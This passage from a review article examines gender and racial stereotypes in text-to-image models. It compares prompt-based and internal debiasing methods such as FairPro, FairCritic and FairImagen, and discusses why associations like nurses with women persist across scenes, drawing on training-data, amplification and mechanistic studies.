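| Qwen-Image, FairPro | 0.800 | 0.724 | 0.813 | 0.889 |

On both models, FairPro helped least with expanded prompts. Some of these already describe a man or a woman, and FairPro is designed to leave such details alone, so it can't undo those that an earlier rewriter added. On the prompts from *TIBET*, an older benchmark, FairPro's overall gains were about half as large as on CompBias.

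Simpler fixes did worse. Adding the same fairness instruction to every prompt raised the score for bare occupations from 0.859 to 0.880 on Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 on SANA. Rewriting the user's prompt hardly changed the score on either model. One rewrite turned "a doctor" into "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which describes varied places rather than varied people.

### "Ensure diversity" on five models

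Users can also write the instruction themselves. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* compared plain prompts such as "A CEO in an office" with versions that added "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch; avoid stereotypes", using ten images of each on five models. The table shows the share of women without and with the instruction. The last column, calculated from the published shares, is the average distance from an even split in percentage points.

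| | CEO | Nurse | Software engineer | Teacher | Athlete | Distance from even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70→100% | 30→29% | 60→100% | 70→60% | 90→71% | 22→30 |
| Imagen 4 | 50→90% | 100→40% | 0→90% | 100→100% | 40→100% | 32→38 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56→33% | 100→100% | 0→43% | 90→100% | 40→22% | 31→30 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0→60% | 100→100% | 0→30% | 100→100% | 0→100% | 50→36 |
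| Grok-2 | 0→100% | 100→100% | 0→100% | 100→100% | 0→10% | 50→48 |

The researchers conclude that Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo diversified strongly, that Grok-2 often overcorrected and that DALL·E 3 responded little. The changes on FLUX.1-dev were smaller and varied by role. But only Stable Diffusion XL Turbo moved clearly closer to an even gender split. Imagen 4 changed a great deal and ended up slightly further from one. With ten images per prompt, DALL·E 3's rise from 60% to 100% women among software engineers could be chance, but Grok-2's jump from 0% to 100% is too large to be chance.

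The same problem occurs with race. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's nurses went from all white to all Black, and its teachers from all white to all Asian. Imagen 4's chief executives went from all white to 89% Asian and 11% Black. These percentages exclude people the annotators placed in other groups.

The wording may be part of the problem, because a model that generates each image separately can't use the other images to produce diversity "across the batch". It can only apply the word "diversity" to each image individually, for instance by drawing a Black woman every time. A program that adds a randomly chosen gender and ethnicity to each prompt would avoid this.

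Automatic prompt rewriting adds another uncertainty to the Imagen 4 results. If the researchers used Google Cloud's default settings, a language model rewrote both versions of every prompt. Their records list the model, occupation and prompt type, but not the rewritten text.

### Correcting pictures of two people

An instruction that helps with portraits may fail when the composition changes. Wan and Chang found that DALL·E 3 followed gender stereotypes much more in pictures of two people than in portraits, so they tried to correct the two-person pictures by adding a condition to the prompt that all individuals can hold either job "irrespective of their gender". They adapted this wording from ENTIGEN, an earlier benchmark. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarises ENTIGEN's results as modest gains that remained sensitive to phrasing.

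For the ten most biased occupations, the added wording lowered the Stereotype Score from 92 to 26, meaning that the share of people matching the stereotype fell from 96% to 63%. For pairs of senior and junior roles, the score fell from 19 to −11, and the share fell from 59% to 44%. Wan and Chang call this reversal overshooting, but it is mild, and the new share is closer to an even split than the old one. If they used the same number of images as in the original test, the margin of error is at least five points.

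Their own method, FairCritic, bases the instruction on the generated images. DALL·E 3 generates several pictures, and GPT-4 with vision checks them for bias. If it finds any, it writes guidelines, such as a call for more "role diversity", which go into the next prompt. One round lowered the occupational score from 47 to 2 and the score for senior and junior roles from 19 to 5.

The comparison with the simple instruction is fair only for the senior and junior roles, where the scores were 5 and −11. For occupations, Wan and Chang tried the simple instruction on the ten most biased jobs and FairCritic on all 40. Opposite stereotypes in different pairs could also cancel out to give an average of 2. Wan and Chang tested FairCritic only on DALL·E 3, and didn't check whether guidelines written for one pair of jobs would work for another, or for a group of five.

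### Asking for the opposite of the stereotype

To test whether naming a person's gender or race overrides a model's default, Dai and colleagues compared *IMPLICIT-Bench*'s requests for a stereotype with its requests for the opposite. The benchmark takes its stereotypes from two collections of sentences that people wrote to test language models. Twelve raters judged a sample of 100 associations, and 76% of their answers confirmed that the association was a real stereotype.

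Across all scenes, Qwen-Image followed 72% of requests for the stereotype and 48% of requests for its opposite. The gap depended on how often the three images from the scene's neutral prompt had already shown the stereotype:

| Neutral images showing the stereotype | Stereotype request succeeds | Opposite request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 38% | about 38% |
| One or two | 81% | about 53% |
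| All three | 97% | 54% |

The 97% is unsurprising, because a model that always draws a man will also draw one when asked. A stronger default didn't make the opposite request less successful, but the failures more often showed the stereotype. In scenes where all three neutral images showed the stereotype, 31% of the images for the opposite request showed it too, compared with 3% in scenes where none did. On Stable Diffusion 3, the share in the scenes with the strongest defaults was 48%. Qwen-Image drew a man for "a woman mover helping with relocation" in every image the researchers sampled.

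These rates don't apply to prompts in general. Dai and colleagues chose the scenes because Qwen-Image's neutral images leaned towards the stereotype, and some of the contrasts are hard to show in an image, such as an "intimidating" commander versus a "kind and compassionate" one. They also tested two commercial models, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, but only on the neutral prompts. Better prompt following evidently doesn't prevent stereotyping in details the prompt leaves open, since GPT Image 2 depicted the requested scene in 99.6% of its images but had the highest average stereotype rating of the four models, 3.5 out of 5.

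### Fixes that need to know the stereotype

Dai and colleagues then tried to reduce the defaults on Qwen-Image in two ways. One was to have a language model rewrite the neutral prompt. The other, steering, shifts the numbers that represent the prompt away from a text describing the stereotype and towards one describing its opposite. They scored each image as

S = 100 × Y × (1 − b/5)

where Y is 1 if the image still shows the requested scene and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the stereotype rating from 0 to 5. A method therefore earns nothing for removing a stereotype by drawing something else. The unmodified model averaged 27.4. The table shows the change from that score.

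| Information given to the method | Rewriting | Best steering |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | not tested |
| Closest match in the list of stereotypes | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Closest match, excluding the scene's own | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| The scene's own stereotype | +8.6 | +9.5 |

Without a hint, the rewriter turned "a mover" into "a professional mover" "dressed in work attire", which specifies the clothes but not the gender. With the hint, it added "regardless of gender". The closest match was the scene's own stereotype only 40% of the time. When the researchers removed that entry from the list, the next match usually concerned a different stereotype, even if the subject was similar.

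The gains may be smaller than they look. The unmodified model's rating of 3.39 matches that of the images the researchers used to select the scenes, and those images overstate the bias because the scenes were selected on them. New images would probably score somewhat lower even without a fix. When InternVL3 served as a second judge on a sample of 297 scenes, no method showed a significant improvement in S. The comparison between rows is more reliable because every method produced new images, and it suggests that a fix rarely carries over from one stereotype to another.

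### New occupations, old prompts

Results are better when the stereotype stays the same and only the occupation changes. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, edit the numerical representation of the prompt in Stable Diffusion 3. They start from prompts that mention gender or race and look for a simplified representation that keeps most of the meaning but not the differences between groups. In symbols, they choose a projection P that minimises

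−Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

The first term rewards keeping the variation between prompts (Σ), the second penalises keeping any of the groups' average representations (B), and λ sets the balance between them. The method then adds random shifts towards one group or another, because otherwise the generated people can look androgynous.

FairImagen was tuned on 20 occupations and tested on 100 others, with 12 images of each. The fairness score for gender is 1 for an even split and 0 for a single gender. FairImagen raised the score from 0.17 to 0.56, which is equivalent to reducing the majority gender's share from 92% to 72%. Adding a request such as "Please avoid gender bias" to the prompt raised it to only 0.29, equivalent to a share of 85%.

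When half the prompts specified a man and half a woman, the score was 0.73. It should have been 1, so either the model did not follow some of the prompts or the labels were wrong. The labels came from DeepFace, which gave doubtful results for nurses in Gupta and Brown's study.

Fu and colleagues also tested prompts for which they consider a male figure correct, including "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith". Specifying genders produced some female popes and blacksmiths, while FairImagen mostly kept the figures male. They see FairImagen's result as sensitivity to context, but a method that fails to overcome very strong associations would give the same result. Testing a job such as carpenter, which is almost always male in the images but not by definition, would help distinguish the two explanations.

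Training can also build a correction into the model, but the automated prompt search described earlier could still find prompts that made a corrected model produce skewed images. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* also found skews with prompts that didn't mention an occupation. People playing music were mostly men, and the words "pink", "child" and "reading" led to images of women whatever the place. A correction trained only on job titles may leave such associations intact, so a good test would keep whole activities and descriptive words, as well as occupations, out of the training data.

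### Do the clothes and tools change too?

These studies mostly count the people in the images. Park, An and colleagues come closest to measuring anything else. They use two scores for how much the images from one prompt differ from each other, and FairPro increased variety on both. But the scores combine pose, clothing, background and everything else, so they can't show whether the women in the new images have the same tools as the men. In Fu and colleagues' images of chief executives, correcting for gender and race together also changed the background and style.

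Suppose a model draws 95 male mechanics and 5 female ones, and 90% of the men but only 40% of the women are holding a tool. A correction then makes half the mechanics women and changes nothing else. An auditor who counted only gender would judge the correction a complete success, but the share of mechanics holding a tool would fall from about 88% to 65%, because more of them would be women, who are shown with tools less often. *Strike a POSE* found a difference of this kind between women and men in uncorrected images. To check whether a correction removes it, an auditor would record clothes, tools and activity separately for each gender, before and after the correction, and repeat the comparison in a scene unrelated to the job.

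## Why do some associations outlast a change of scene?

An image model may still depict a nurse in a supermarket as a woman because most training pictures of nurses show women, because the model settles the person's appearance before the surroundings can affect it, or because it is bad at combining ideas that seldom occur together. These explanations can overlap, since training data can create an association that the model's internal workings then carry into every scene. Kolli and colleagues tested none of them, so the evidence comes from other studies, often of older models.

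### Words and people in the training data

Text-to-image models learn from captioned pictures. If the word "nurse" mostly accompanies pictures of women, a model that fits its data well will link the word to women.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in a public dataset of captioned web images. For more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in pictures whose captions contain the word. They compared this with the share of women in images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, which were trained on parts of a larger dataset of the same kind. The two shares correlated at 0.80, so the share in the dataset accounts for about 64% of the variation between categories in the generated images.

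This correlation doesn't show whether the model exaggerates the skews in its data. If the model doubled every skew, the correlation would be just as strong.

The results for race were inconclusive because many categories had too few pictures of people who aren't white. But the dataset does contain racial associations. In pictures whose captions include crime-related words, people labelled Black were 51% more common than in the dataset as a whole, and people labelled Middle Eastern were about three times as common.

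### Does the model exaggerate its data?

A model that learned the gender balance of its training pictures should reproduce it, but Stable Diffusion seemed to make it more extreme. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, investigated why. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training pictures whose captions contain the job title. They also generated 500 images from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They measured amplification as

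A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training pictures. Women made up 10% of the generated engineers and 25% of those in the training pictures, so A is 40 − 25, or 15 points.

Much of this gap comes from comparing training captions, some of which mention gender, with test prompts that don't. Captions often mention gender when it is unusual for the job. They did so for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. If 20 of 100 mechanics in the training pictures are women, about 6 of the women and 56 of the men would have captions that don't mention gender, so women make up only about 10% of that group. That makes 10% a fairer comparison for the test prompts than 20%.

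Choosing more comparable captions reduced the measured amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Training captions | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Random captions with the job title | 12.6 points |
| Random captions, excluding those that mention gender | 8.7 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.8 points |
| Most similar, excluding those that mention gender | 4.4 points |

With the original captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.7 points, and to 2.1 points for captions that don't mention gender. These averages leave out occupations whose skew changed direction between training and generation, so they don't cover every way the model can depart from its data.

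These results suggest that adding detail to a prompt should move the gender balance towards that of training pictures with similar captions, which could weaken or strengthen a stereotype. Women made up 9% of the people generated from "A portrait photo of an attorney", but 65% of those from "A photo of an attorney at work".

Few training captions probably describe a nurse in a laundromat, so the model has to combine what it learned about nurses with what it learned about laundromats. If pictures of laundromats show women and men about equally often, the word "nurse" would determine the person's gender. This would explain why neutral scenes hardly change the gender of generated nurses, but nobody seems to have tested it against training pictures of nurses in different places.

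The settings used during generation matter too. Many diffusion models predict each denoising step both with and without the prompt, then exaggerate the difference:

guided prediction = with prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

In a simplified case where this affects only gender, the model draws equal numbers of men and women without a prompt, and three men for every woman with a prompt. Setting w to 1 would raise the odds of drawing a man from 3:1 to 9:1, and the share of men from 75% to 90%.

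In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) tested Stable Diffusion and models of coloured digits and faces, and found that generation settings could raise or lower bias without any change to the trained model. ContextBias held its settings constant across scenes, so those settings can't explain differences between scenes, though they could strengthen a skew in all of them.

### From the word "nurse" to a person

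For the prompt "a photo of a nurse in a supermarket", a typical diffusion model works roughly as follows:

1. The text encoder splits the prompt into words or parts of words and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. In CLIP's encoder, each vector depends only on the text up to that point. The vector for "nurse" is therefore the same whether "in a clinic" or "in a supermarket" follows.
2. The image starts as noise. At each step, every region of the image compares itself with the word vectors and takes in a weighted mixture of them. This is cross-attention. The region that becomes a person may draw mainly on "nurse", and the region behind it on "supermarket".
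3. The network removes some noise and repeats the comparison on the result. Early steps mostly settle the layout, and later ones add detail.

Some newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, process words and image regions together, so the word vectors can also change during image generation.

The role could therefore influence a person's gender in the text encoder, through cross-attention, or by shaping the figure in the first few denoising steps. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) gives some evidence about the first possibility. The researchers used CLIP without an image generator, adjusting images until they matched "A successful student in university". A second CLIP model labelled 98 of the 100 resulting images as men, so a gender default can exist without a denoising network. But the method also uses CLIP's image encoder, so the default may not come from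 the text encoder, and the labels came from a related model that may share the same bias.

Studies disagree about when gender appears during denoising. *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) tracked images of an "Iranian person" in FLUX.1. Age and beards formed within the first three steps, gender formed at the seventh, and little changed after the twentieth. *LightFair* (2025) reports that gender was almost indistinguishable 30% of the way through generating a "male doctor", and that hair and facial features appeared later.

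Both can be right, because the model may settle a feature before it is visible. *Strike a POSE* tested this by switching the gender in the prompt after the early steps of generation, and as few as half the images showed the second gender. The researchers also averaged the model's predictions for "man" and "woman" in the early steps, then used the requested gender for the rest. Across four generators, this removed 79–97% of the measured gap in pose, activity and other aspects of composition, and at least 95% of images still showed the requested gender.

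This intervention shows that early steps can determine how a person looks, but it changed the gender word, not the role or place. A test of the role could start with the prompt "a person in a supermarket" and change "person" to "nurse" after a few steps. If fewer nurses then looked like women than when "nurse" was in the prompt from the start, part of the word's usual effect on apparent gender must come from those early steps.

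### Changing the features that control gender

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for and altered the parts of a model that control gender, age and race. They recorded activity in the narrowest layer of Stable Diffusion's denoising network. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, re-expressed this activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then used a small classifier to find the features that most influenced an attribute such as gender, and strengthened or weakened those features during generation.

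The bias score is the distance from equal shares, so 0 means no bias. Averaged over four occupations, the intervention changed it as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.046 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.049 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.401 |

For gender, this is equivalent to cutting the majority's share from about 90% to 53%. The much smaller change for race fits the researchers' remark that some racial features are hard to identify.

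In a separate model that generates faces without prompts, altering the selected features lowered the gender score from 0.226 to 0.002, while altering the most active neurons lowered it only to 0.190. Some features controlled short hair or a moustache. Another controlled a side-on pose and affected both apparent age and gender, so a model may not store gender separately from pose.

The researchers changed the features and observed the result, which is causal evidence that the features influence the gender of the people depicted. It doesn't show that "nurse" activates the same features in a clinic and a supermarket. Recording the active features in both scenes and then suppressing them would test this. Using the method on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image would also require adapting it to their transformer networks, which Shi and colleagues left to future work.

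### Mice chasing cats and assistants in pink hats

Models also fail to combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Malakouti and Kovashka found that models prompted for a mouse chasing a cat often drew a cat chasing a mouse. They scored how well each image matched the requested prompt and the reversed one, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the prompt described the rare direction, as in the mouse chasing the cat, images from all five models matched the reversed prompt better, by 10 to 23 points.

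They then trained Stable Diffusion XL further on related scenes, such as a mouse chasing a boy and a girl chasing a cat. The gap between the match with the reversed scene and the match with the requested scene fell from 23.1 to 7.9 points. This supports their view that common scenes in the data crowd out rare ones, because changing the training examples changed the errors. But the training mostly made the usual scene less likely, lowering its match from 79.7 to 65.8, while the match with the requested scene rose only from 56.6 to 57.9.

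A picture of a woman in scrubs choosing apples contains everything in the prompt "a nurse in a supermarket", so the model hasn't failed to combine anything. Failures to combine elements matter more when the prompt contradicts the association, as with a Black doctor treating white children.

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *How Bias Binds*, studied combinations closer to those in ContextBias. They added clothes and accessories to occupational prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, generating 200 images per occupation. Their score is 0 for an even gender split and higher for a more uneven one:

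| | Role alone | With accessories |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Chief executive | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Mechanic | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Nurse | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Secretary | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Average of all tested occupations | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average score didn't change, but the scores for mechanics and nurses fell sharply. Individual items had opposite effects on different jobs. Green hats, for example, increased the skew for assistants but reduced it for farmers and guards. CLIP assigned the gender labels, so a hat may sometimes have changed the label rather than the apparent gender of the person in the image.

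Li and colleagues also removed the "woman" component from the vectors of selected words in "an assistant wearing a pink hat". Editing "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone made little difference. Editing the whole phrase "an assistant" or "a pink hat" produced a person with male features, and editing both phrases left a hat with nobody wearing it. The researchers suggest that information spreads between neighbouring words. These are example images, not measured rates, but they come from an intervention and suggest that gender information isn't confined to the job title.

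Images of nurses changed with accessories in this study but hardly changed with place in ContextBias, possibly because "wearing a scarf" describes the person, while "in a laundromat" describes the background. The two studies also used different models, so a fair test would add accessories and places to prompts for the same role, using one model.

### Gender, gloves and the shared default

Training data is the best-supported source of persistent gender associations, and the experiments on internal features show one way a model can carry such an association into an image. The most likely reason the association survives a new scene is that the model generates the person mainly from the role word, and a neutral place adds little information about gender to counter it, though this is still an inference.

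There is less evidence about tools. Welders' gloves probably persist because "welder" accompanies gloves in training pictures, but none of these studies counted them. A model could also draw the gloves in a supermarket without failing to combine concepts, since a welder could wear them there. Some items may persist partly because gender does. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) found that suits and bow ties leaned masculine in several versions of the model, so waiters may keep their ties in a park partly because the model still draws them as men. Comparing "a male waiter" with "a female waiter" in the same places would show how much the link between waiters and ties depends on gender.

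No direct evidence shows that any of the three explanations accounts for the drift towards a shared default in unrelated scenes. Much of the drift may come from the benchmark, which uses overlapping sets of unrelated places for different roles. The model might also fall back on common features when it has seen few similar combinations. In the dataset that Girrbach and colleagues labelled, 42% of the detected people were men and 35% were women, so one might expect more men in unrelated scenes. The concentration score can't show whether that happened.

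A follow-up could assign unrelated places so that no two roles share one. If the images still became more alike, shared places couldn't be the whole explanation. If the drift were also stronger for pairings of role and place that are rarer in the training captions, that would support the idea that the model falls back on what is common.
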